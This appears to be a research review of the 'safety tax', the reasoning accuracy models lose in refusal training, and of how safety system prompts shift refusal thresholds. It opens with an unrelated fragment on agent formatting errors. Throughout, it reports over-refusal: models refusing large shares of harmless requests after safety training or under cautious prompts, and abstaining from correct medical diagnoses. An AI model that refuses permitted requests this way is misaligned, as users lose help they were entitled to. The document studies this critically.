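The larger gap is that none of these experiments tests an agent on a long task, which may involve hundreds of formatted calls. If formatting caused errors in 1% of calls and none were corrected, a task with 50 calls would succeed only about 61% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the actual failure rate could be much lower. It could also be higher, because real schemas are longer and sometimes contain errors. Ray's calendar test ends with the entry, so it doesn't show whether an agent would correct the 180-minute meeting or plan the rest of the day around it.

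## Reasoning before and after safety training

Researchers measure the effect of refusal training by testing a model before and after it. They have mostly done this with open-weight reasoning models, and they disagree about whether such a model must lose accuracy to become safe.

### From the alignment tax to the safety tax

Askell, Bai and colleagues discussed an "alignment tax" before reasoning models existed, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The term refers to the possibility that aligned models are weaker than raw ones. They tested a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

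On two Python tests, the prompt lowered the scores of smaller models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly, by an amount that did not depend much on model size. Changing the test's formatting affected scores far more than the prompt did. In this early measurement, then, the prompt, which left the weights unchanged, caused almost no loss of capability in large models. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive measures might still reduce capability.

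*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the narrower term "safety tax" for the reasoning accuracy that a model loses in refusal training.

### How training on refusals reaches other skills

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning, which works as follows:

1. Collect harmful requests and pair each with a target reply. For a reasoning model, the target includes the thinking as well as the refusal.
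2. Run the model on a request and its target, and record the probability it gives to each token of the target.
3. Compute the loss, −Σ ln p(tokenₜ | request, earlier tokens).
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat for every example, usually going through the dataset several times.

This loss has no term that preserves the model's mathematical ability, and the size of its adjustments has little to do with safety. It pushes up the score of each target token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. A token with a probability of 0.05 gets a push 19 times as strong as one with a probability of 0.95. Training on text in an unfamiliar style therefore changes the model a great deal, even when the style is irrelevant to whether the model refuses.

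That decision happens early in the reply. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared a small model's next-token distributions with and without a safety instruction, on 500 replies to harmful requests. The difference peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. The standard loss gives every token the same weight, so in a 300-token target, nine tenths of the loss terms come from text after the model has decided.

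### A thousand refusals

Huang and colleagues started from three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, s1.1, LIMO and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, all derived from the chat model Qwen-32B-Instruct. They trained each model for five passes over 1,000 examples, updating all the weights. The examples came from one of two datasets. The researchers' own dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs each harmful request with the same short passage of thinking and a flat refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains answers from a larger DeepSeek model, each preceded by long thinking.

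The table shows the results for s1.1-32B in percent. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that received a harmful answer, according to a moderation model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
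| Qwen-32B-Instruct, the parent | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but the model then scored below its parent on all three tests, so it had lost everything the reasoning training had added. The short thinking in the examples may have caused this by teaching the model to think briefly about everything. The smaller loss after SafeChain would fit that explanation, but SafeChain removed only about half of the harmful answers.

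The SafeChain losses are less certain. AIME has 30 problems, so a fall from 40% to 30% means the model solved three fewer. The 43-point fall on MATH500 after DirectRefusal is far too large to be due to chance.

On GPQA, the other two models lost about 15 points each after DirectRefusal. After SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only one point, perhaps because a related model had written the data. LIMO lost eight points, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model can therefore lose reasoning accuracy in safety training without becoming safer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models trade accuracy for safety.

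The measure of harm is also rough. In one of the paper's examples, correctly giving the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word counts as harmful. The two metrics, reasoning accuracy and harmful answers, would not show whether a model had started refusing harmless requests.

### The same refusals with smaller changes to the weights

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same DirectRefusal data and largely avoided it. They changed only the form of the update. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

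W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here r is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ordinary fine-tuning can change 16.8 million numbers separately, while LoRA with a rank of 1 sets only 8,192.

When Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model for safety, the change in most layers had an effective rank of about 40 to 100. Earlier research suggests that one or a few directions inside a model control refusal, so most of that change may have been unnecessary. They therefore restricted the change to rank 1. Models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and stayed close to their original accuracy in mathematics, science and code. The largest model scored slightly lower on the coding tests, and the smallest improved across tasks.

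These results leave out over-refusal, which also matters. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) included DirectRefusal as a baseline in LoRA experiments on another family of models. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests and the refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions, both in percent.

| Model | Reasoning before | After | False refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
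| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 40.6 | 5.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 64.0 | 1.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 74.3 | 0.8 | 32.0 |

The two larger models reasoned almost as well after the training as before, but they refused between a third and two thirds of the safe questions. Reasoning tests alone would not have revealed this problem. The training also made the models only moderately safer. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers fell from 52.7% to 38.5%.

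Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. They trained six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before they start thinking, whether to refuse. They found that the trained models' reasoning was comparable to that of the original models.

### Safety data in the model's own words

If safety training harms reasoning because the training text is unfamiliar to the model, familiar text should do less harm. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the target model restate each example's thinking and answer in its own words before training it on the result. They kept the original wherever the restatement ran too long or turned into commentary on the task. Their main model was s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in *Safety Tax*,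 and they updated all its weights. It averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training, and the table shows its average afterwards.

| Safety dataset | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

The average share of safe replies stayed above 96% in every case. Rewriting removed about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal but only a fifth of the loss from STAR-1, a set of carefully filtered examples with longer reasoning. The model still lost at least nine points with rewritten data. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal and to 60.1% with the rewritten version.

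The loss disappeared only when Xie and colleagues combined rewriting with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. Accuracy was then 59.2%, and safe replies rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. It is unclear how much the rewriting contributed, because the comparison run with the original wording left all three safety scores unchanged, so the training in that run apparently had no effect.

Results also vary a lot from run to run. Accuracy after training on what appear to be 600 original DirectRefusal examples was 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in another, so a difference of a few points between two methods means little here.

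In the same paper, training on just ten examples from DirectRefusal raised a model's share of safe replies from 38.3% to 89.3%. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that training activates knowledge the model already has. But the model then answered only 51.8% of XSTest's safe questions, down from 100%, so it had learned to refuse but not much about when to. A model trained on the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests, did better, answering 81.2%, while one trained on just ten of the set's harmful examples answered 43.8%.

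*ThinkSafe* trains a model on safety data that the model writes itself. The method puts an instruction to refuse before each harmful request, which is often enough to produce a refusal, and keeps the replies that a safety classifier accepts. It then trains the model to give those replies without the instruction. Trained with LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B lost half a point of reasoning accuracy, and its false refusals on XSTest rose from 1.2% to 2.0%.

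Fu and colleagues argue that even self-written examples are a poor target, because the model has to imitate a fixed text instead of correcting what it would write now. In their method, the model replies to a request without any instruction. A frozen copy then processes the same reply with a safety instruction in front, and training moves the model's next-token distribution towards the copy's at each position, changing almost nothing where the two already agree. This is close to the "context distillation" of Askell and colleagues, who trained a model to behave as if their long prompt were always there, but used general text rather than the model's own replies.

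Fu and colleagues tested five models with full fine-tuning and report that average reasoning scores held steady or rose in two of them. The results differ when the three mathematics and science tests are considered separately from the two coding tests. All figures are in percent.

| Model | Maths and science before | After | Coding before | After | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
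| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.9 | 54.2 | 39.4 | 38.7 | 65.9 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.5 | 70.9 | 68.3 | 73.6 | 49.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 82.7 | 84.5 | 92.4 | 27.3 | 1.9 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.8 | 67.4 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 73.3 | 32.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 74.1 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 54.8 | 8.8 |

Mathematics and science scores fell in all five models, though by about a point or less in three of them. The overall gains for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B came entirely from coding. The coding tests penalized repetition to keep long drafts from looping, so the improvement may partly reflect tidier output. Refusals of harmless requests rose from under 2% to between 4% and 12%.

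### Safety training with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning scores each reply a model writes and makes high-scoring replies more likely. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train on safety and reasoning at the same time. For mathematics, software checks the final answer, and for code, it runs the program. For harmful requests, another language model gives four scores: whether the thinking assesses the request's safety, whether the thinking and the answer are free of harmful content, whether they agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice.

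Each batch of training examples yields one direction of change for the safety tasks, g_s, and another for the reasoning tasks, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, the software replaces g_s with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) · g_r

In a model with only two weights, let g_r be (1, 0) and g_s be (−1, 2). The formula gives (0, 2), so the safety update still changes the second weight as much as before but no longer undoes the reasoning update to the first. Sun and colleagues prove that a safety update corrected this way does not reduce reasoning performance, to a first approximation. The guarantee covers only small steps and the reasoning tasks in the training mixture, so other abilities can still get worse.

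After safety training, average accuracy on five general tests rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for one with 14 billion. These averages show no overall loss, but the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 67.7% to 64.6% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The main results for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, include only one general test, MMLU, on which its score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

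Over-refusal was a larger problem. The 7-billion-parameter model originally refused 4.7% of harmless requests on three benchmarks. After safety training it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if the training data also included harmless requests that look harmful. The safety scores reported with the model's reasoning results match those of the version trained without such requests. So the model that kept its reasoning ability was apparently the one that refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

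### Where the refusal sentence stands

Part of this over-refusal may come from the wording of the training examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split typical safety responses into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reasons that follow it. They trained four base models with no earlier instruction tuning on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Only the structure of the safety responses differed between versions. The table gives the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered. The first two columns cover harmless prompts that look harmful, and the third covers harmful ones.

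| Safety responses in training | XSTest, safe | OKTest | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal first, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Refusal among the reasons | 58% | 52% | 3% |
| Refusal last | 60% | 54% | 4% |
| Refusal only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 6% |

Moving the same sentence from the start to the end raised compliance with XSTest's safe questions by 21 points. This resembles the effect of putting an answer field before a reasoning field, since a reply that opens with "Sorry" contains the refusal before any reasoning about the request. Kim and Kim's explanation is that the stock phrase becomes tied to surface features of harmful prompts, such as the word "shoot". Compliance on XSTest rose further, to 80%, when the reasons named the specific request instead of just "such behaviour", while the model answered 5% of the harmful prompts in the last column.

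The experiment provides no evidence on the safety tax itself, because Kim and Kim compared general ability only among versions trained with safety examples. The averages for the Llama-3.1-8B versions were within a point of each other. On MMLU, the version trained only on reasons scored lowest of the three for Llama and highest of the three for Mistral-7B, so there is no consistent pattern.

### Content, style and extra training

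A before-and-after comparison shows the combined effect of at least three things: the content of the safety data, its style, and the additional training itself. Fine-tuning on any narrow set of texts can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier. To isolate the effect of safety content, researchers would need a control, such as a copy of the model trained for just as long on harmless requests with equally short, stereotyped replies from another source. If that copy also lost 30 points, the refusals would not be the cause. The main comparisons in these papers lack such a control.

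Two studies vary one factor at a time, to some extent. Xie and colleagues kept the content and changed the style, which recovered 30 of the 39 points lost to DirectRefusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman kept both and used LoRA to change how the weights were updated, which recovered nearly all of the loss. Both results suggest that the largest losses come from how the training works, not from what it teaches. However, changing the style may also have changed the length of the thinking, and LoRA may protect a model from any kind of fine-tuning.

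Xie and colleagues limited each response, including the model's thinking, to 5,000 tokens. s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the chat model it came from scored 57.4%. Many of s1.1-7B's answers were probably unfinished, so a change in the length of its thinking could look like a change in ability. None of these accuracy scores shows whether training also changed how confident the models were.

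### From small open models to frontier models

Huang and colleagues describe their two-stage procedure as a simplified version of how companies build reasoning models. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a late stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful while also refining its reasoning. A last stage that contains only refusals is much harsher on reasoning, because it doesn't reward the model for still solving equations.

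*SAVeR²* gives a rough measure of how much mixing matters. When Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning tasks from the 7-billion-parameter model's training, its score fell from 93.1% to 90.6% on a mathematics test and from 33.7% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. These drops are small compared with the losses from DirectRefusal.

Model size is a less reliable guide to how much reasoning ability a model loses. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on SafeChain, the average reasoning score fell by 12.7 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 5.1 points at 1.7 billion, and did not fall at 8 billion. But the 32-billion-parameter models in *Safety Tax* lost a lot of reasoning ability. Their training used only harmful requests and a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, five times as high as Fu and colleagues used.

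The losses of 20 to 40 points are therefore best read as a warning about one way of training, and they probably overstate what a frontier model loses. The actual loss is unknown. Only the model's developer could measure it, by training a second version the same way but without the safety data.

### Rewarding safe and useful answers

OpenAI has built a matched pair of this kind, although both models had safety training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They wanted to replace training that teaches a model either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. They give the example of a question about the electrical circuit for igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

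In safe-completion training, the reward depends on the answer itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1. Detailed instructions for a weapon might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining and a safer alternative, so the model can earn a higher reward even when it can't answer the question.

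In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues used two models that resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and had the same architecture, pretraining data and post-training apart from safety training. One had refusal training, and the other had the same amount of safe-completion training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. On dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, the safe-completion model was safer and slightly more helpful. The two models were about equally safe on harmless and malicious requests. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, they were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

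The one setback was that the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious requests for help with illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were less severe.

The largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point, came on malicious requests. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one, much as the training reward does. The averages also include only safe replies, so they don't cover exactly the same replies for both models. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy provide a better check. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal model's in 30%.

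OpenAI also compared o3 with GPT-5, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 was safer by nine percentage points on dual-use requests and ten on malicious ones, but it is also a newer and more capable model, so the improvement can't all be credited to the training method. The matched pair is better evidence that flat refusals deny users some help they could safely have had. The experiments did not measure the safety tax, because they scored safety and helpfulness on sensitive requests and did not include mathematics or programming.

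## Safety system prompts and the threshold for refusing

Anyone who builds a product on a model can make it more cautious by adding a few sentences to the system prompt, without the data, computing power and access to the weights that refusal training requires. Röttger and colleagues found that a safety prompt can make a model refuse more safe questions as well as more unsafe ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study memory and perception, provides separate measures of how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses overall.

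### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply the theory to refusals. They count the refusal of a harmful request as a hit and the refusal of a harmless one as a false alarm. From the hit rate H and the false alarm rate FA, they calculate discriminability, d′, and the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

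c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

The formulas assume that the model scores every request for harmfulness and refuses those above a threshold. The scores for harmless requests form one bell curve, and those for harmful requests form another of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′, and c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

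Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Then d′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and c is 0. With a safety prompt, it refuses 96% of harmful requests and 21% of harmless ones. The z values become 1.75 and −0.81, so d′ is still 2.56, but c falls to −0.47. The model has become more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If it had refused 96% of harmful requests and still only 10% of harmless ones, d′ would have risen to 3.03.

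If the two curves differ in width, d′ can change even when only the threshold has moved. Also, z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%, so researchers add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. This correction noticeably changes the result when there are few requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth use it, as does *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), which uses d′ and c to study how well models predict their own refusals.

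### Seventy-two prompts and thirteen models

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 prompts in eight families, each with a different priority: answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, giving limited safe help, obeying higher-ranking instructions, ignoring instructions inside quoted text, and analysing supplied text without acting on it. Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague refusal prompt is "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit one lists the kinds of request to refuse, and the clearest also covers what to do in doubtful cases.

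Ten open-weight models responded to the same 600 harmful and 250 safe requests, from HarmBench and XSTest, under every prompt. Three commercial models responded to a much smaller sample. The table gives partial η², the share of the variation a factor explains after allowing for the other factors.

| Factor | Criterion c | Discriminability d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt family | 0.286 | 0.080 |
| Clarity of the prompt | 0.188 | 0.014 |
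| Model | 0.942 | 0.914 |

Compared with prompts to answer, prompts to refuse lowered the average refusal threshold c from 0.553 to 0.302, and c fell in all 13 models. Clearer prompts also lowered c, from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. At a typical d′ of 2.37, switching from answer prompts to refusal prompts would raise the refusal rate from 74% to 81% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones.

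Prompts had a smaller effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 under prompts to answer and 2.25 under prompts to rely on evidence. With the threshold held fixed, a gain of that size would mean refusing about three more of every hundred harmful requests and one fewer of every hundred harmless ones. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts a clarifying question as a non-refusal. A model that responds to a harmful request with a question is therefore scored as a miss, even though it has given no harmful help. Prompts to clarify and prompts to rely on evidence both encourage such questions, and these were the two families with significantly lower d′ than the answer prompts.

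The choice of model affected d′ far more than any prompt in the study did. Among the open-weight models, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 3.02 for Google's Gemma-4-31B. With the threshold at the midpoint, a d′ of 0.98 means refusing 69% of harmful and 31% of harmless requests, and a d′ of 3.02 means refusing 93% and 7%. Size explains little of the difference, since Gemma-4-12B scored 2.82 and Llama-3.3-70B 2.29. The distilled model's low score may be partly an artefact, because replies were limited to 512 tokens and a reasoning model can use those up before it refuses.

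The commercial models scored 4.08 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 3.14 (GPT-6 Astra) and 2.88 (Claude Opus 5.5), but on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. The 28 requests common to all models included eight unsafe ones, so a single request could change the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. Gupta and Tanwisuth also excluded empty replies that a provider had blocked, which a user would experience as refusals. These scores are too uncertain to rank the models. The main finding doesn't depend on them, because the ten open-weight models alone give a partial η² of 0.360 for the criterion and 0.063 for discriminability.

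Prompts also changed what models did instead of refusing. Prompts to clarify raised the share of clarifying questions to 47.4%, from 32.3% under the other prompt families. Prompts for safe help raised the share of safe alternatives and limited answers from 2.8% to 6.8%. These figures include a third test, on conflicting instructions.

The safe-help figures are the least reliable. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test, and it was given only the reply. For comparison, one person labelled 105 replies from the commercial models. The judge gave the same label to 18 of the 21 replies the person labelled refusals, but to only 5 of the 27 labelled safe help. It classed 15 of the other 22 as plain compliance and 6 as refusals, so it probably missed much of the models' safe help.

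### The same pattern in other experiments

Two other papers report refusals of both harmful and harmless requests with and without a safety prompt, which is enough to calculate d′ and c for their models. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a long prompt for supportive refusals on subjects such as suicide, drugs and violence, and tests it on XSTest. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) uses MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions about images that look harmful, together with harmful counterparts. Its short prompt forbids help with dangerous or unethical requests. An extended version also lets the model return dummy coordinates when it refuses to mark something in an image.

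| Model and prompt | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B, "You are a helpful assistant" | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, PsychoSafe prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no prompt | 73.8% | 15.3% | 1.66 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, short prompt | 85.2% | 27.7% | 1.64 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, extended prompt | 89.8% | 40.3% | 1.52 | −0.51 |
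| VisionReasoner-7B, no prompt | 48.0% | 2.3% | 1.95 | 1.02 |
| VisionReasoner-7B, short prompt | 61.9% | 5.3% | 1.92 | 0.66 |
| VisionReasoner-7B, extended prompt | 62.3% | 5.7% | 1.89 | 0.63 |

In all three models, c moved much more than d′. The PsychoSafe prompt raised d′ by 0.15, which is within sampling error for XSTest's 450 questions. Although the prompt includes an instruction to treat educational questions as ordinary ones, refusals of safe questions nearly doubled.

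The extra sentence about coordinates is irrelevant to questions that call for an answer in words, yet adding it made Qwen3-VL-8B refuse 12.6 percentage points more of the harmless questions. A developer therefore can't predict from a prompt's wording how much it will increase such refusals.

The short safety prompt lowered VisionReasoner's threshold for refusing, c, by 0.37, almost as much as it lowered Qwen3-VL's (0.42). Shayegani and colleagues write that safety prompts barely changed VisionReasoner's refusals of harmless requests, which is true in percentage points because its threshold started so high that few harmless requests lay near it. Testing a safety prompt on a model that rarely refuses can therefore understate how many more harmless requests the prompt would make a cautious model refuse. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) similarly found that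 a safety prompt made all three of its models safer but had mixed effects on harmless requests.

### Accuracy on ordinary tasks

Very few researchers have tested whether a safety prompt makes a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety, and the existing tests are small, old or reported in little detail. *Mistral 7B* (2023), the paper on an early model from Mistral AI, gives scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten. The model scored 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's own safety prompt and 6.38 with Meta's prompt for Llama 2. The standard deviation over ten runs was at most 0.07, so the losses are probably real, and the wording of the prompt affected their size.

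The newer results show less damage. Barmina and colleagues report that their prompt preserved performance on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate software, includes 56 harmless tasks. Adding descriptions of common attacks to the system prompt changed the number of these tasks completed from 17 to 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 32 to 29 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 34 to 36 for Qwen3-32B, while Qwen3-8B completed 25 both times. Even the largest of these changes could be due to chance. On 20 tasks from another benchmark, scores on a 0-to-1 scale changed by between −0.028 and +0.016.

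None of these comparisons includes a neutral text of the same length as a control, and none shows whether a safety prompt lowers a frontier model's performance on hard mathematics or programming.

Losses are clearer when the task calls for caution. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025), models planned the forces a robot should apply. Safety text in the prompt cut harmful behaviour from 53% to 19% but also cut helpful behaviour from 50% to 39%.

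The largest measured loss is in medicine. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, compared a plain clinical prompt with an evidence-sufficiency prompt. The latter requires the model to list the evidence present and missing, decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis if it is not. On 330 paired tests with complete information and a known diagnosis, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% with the plain prompt to 50.3% with the evidence-sufficiency prompt, while abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

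The loss was 2 points for GPT-5.5, 7 for Claude Opus 4.8, 10 for Grok 4.3 and 58 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The unweighted average is about 19 points, so Gemini must count for more in the overall loss of 30. A language model graded the diagnoses, and no clinician has checked the grades.

The prompt did help where information was missing. In a broader test that included many incomplete cases, the share of unsafely overconfident replies fell from 49.3% to 24.7% according to one judge model, and by 13.1 points according to another. To test whether the headings alone caused this, Afrasyab combined them with an instruction to commit to an answer, and overconfidence rose to 79.8% on a subset of the cases. The instruction to abstain or commit evidently moved the models' threshold for answering, much as a safety prompt moves the threshold for refusing.

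### When more caution is worth the price

A shift in the criterion is a reasonable choice if it prevents more harm than it causes. That depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of error is. In the picture of two bell curves, the total cost of errors is lowest at

c = ln(r) / d′

r = (harmless requests × cost of a false refusal) / (harmful requests × cost of a harmful answer)

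Suppose a harmful answer does as much damage as 100 false refusals, and d′ is 2.56. If harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 10 to 1, r is 0.1 and the best c is −0.90. The model should then refuse 98.5% of harmful requests and 35% of harmless ones. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1, r is 10 and the best c is +0.90, so the model should refuse 65% of harmful requests and 1.5% of harmless ones. The same model therefore needs a low threshold for refusing in a product with the first mix of requests and a high threshold in a product with the second. A system prompt suits this better than refusal training, because each product can have its own prompt while sharing the same weights.

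Nobody knows r precisely. The calculation also assumes that everyday harmless requests are as hard to tell from harmful ones as the harmless requests in the test, but most everyday requests are far from the threshold. The harm from a false refusal also varies, because a clarifying question or a safe alternative inconveniences the user less than a flat refusal.

In Afrasyab's results, replies that were neither correct nor abstentions, presumably wrong diagnoses, fell from 7.0% to 3.3% on the complete cases. By a rough estimate, about eight correct diagnoses were lost for each wrong one the prompt prevented. A hospital might accept that for a disease whose treatment is dangerous, but would be unlikely to accept it for every patient. With GPT-5.5, it would lose very few correct diagnoses.

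A prompt that lowers d′ causes avoidable false refusals, because changing the threshold alone could have given the same protection with fewer of them. This seems to have happened to Qwen3-VL-8B on another of Shayegani and colleagues' tests, in which the images are mostly innocent and the harm is in the question. The extended prompt raised its refusals of harmful questions from 78.0% to 98.5% and of harmless ones from 0% to 43.7%. With the usual correction for the zero, d′ fell from about 3.7 to 2.3. At the original d′, lowering the threshold would have reached 98.5% with about 6% false refusals. That figure could be as high as 18%, because 300 questions are too few to distinguish a true rate of 0% from one of 1%, but even 18% is less than half the rate with the extended prompt.

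A safety prompt is also of little use if the model still produces the output that does the harm. Shayegani and colleagues gave VisionReasoner the same harmful questions as requests to draw a box around an object, which is output a robot might act on. The model refused 3.9% of these requests without a safety prompt and 2.7% with the short one.

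## Effects on calibration

An instruction to abstain when unsure, like the one in Afrasyab's clinical prompt, helps only if the model is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Deployment measures can weaken this link between confidence and accuracy, by an amount that depends partly on how one measures confidence.

### Three readings of confidence

Suppose a model has to name the year of a treaty, and its next-token distribution gives one year a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Its confidence in the first year, measured by token probability, is 60%. Its stated confidence may be different, for example if the reply adds "I am 95% sure". A third measure is agreement among samples, which is how often the most common year comes back when someone asks the question many times.

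Agreement depends on the temperature. In this example it approaches 60% at a temperature of 1 and 69% at 0.5, and it is 100% at zero, although lowering the temperature gives the model no more information about the treaty. A developer who lowers the temperature to make replies more consistent therefore also makes them look more certain to anyone who judges certainty by how often an answer is repeated.

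Token probabilities require no extra question, but in an open-ended reply they are spread over many wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Measuring agreement among replies avoids this problem if the software groups the replies by meaning before counting, but it requires several replies per question. Stated confidence needs only one reply, but it is text the model learned to produce, like the rest of that reply.

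### Expected calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 90% confidence. Before an intervention, 90 are right, so the ECE is 0. Afterwards, only 75 are right but confidence is still 90%, so the ECE is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15. Any loss of accuracy, such as the safety tax, therefore also worsens calibration unless confidence falls with it.

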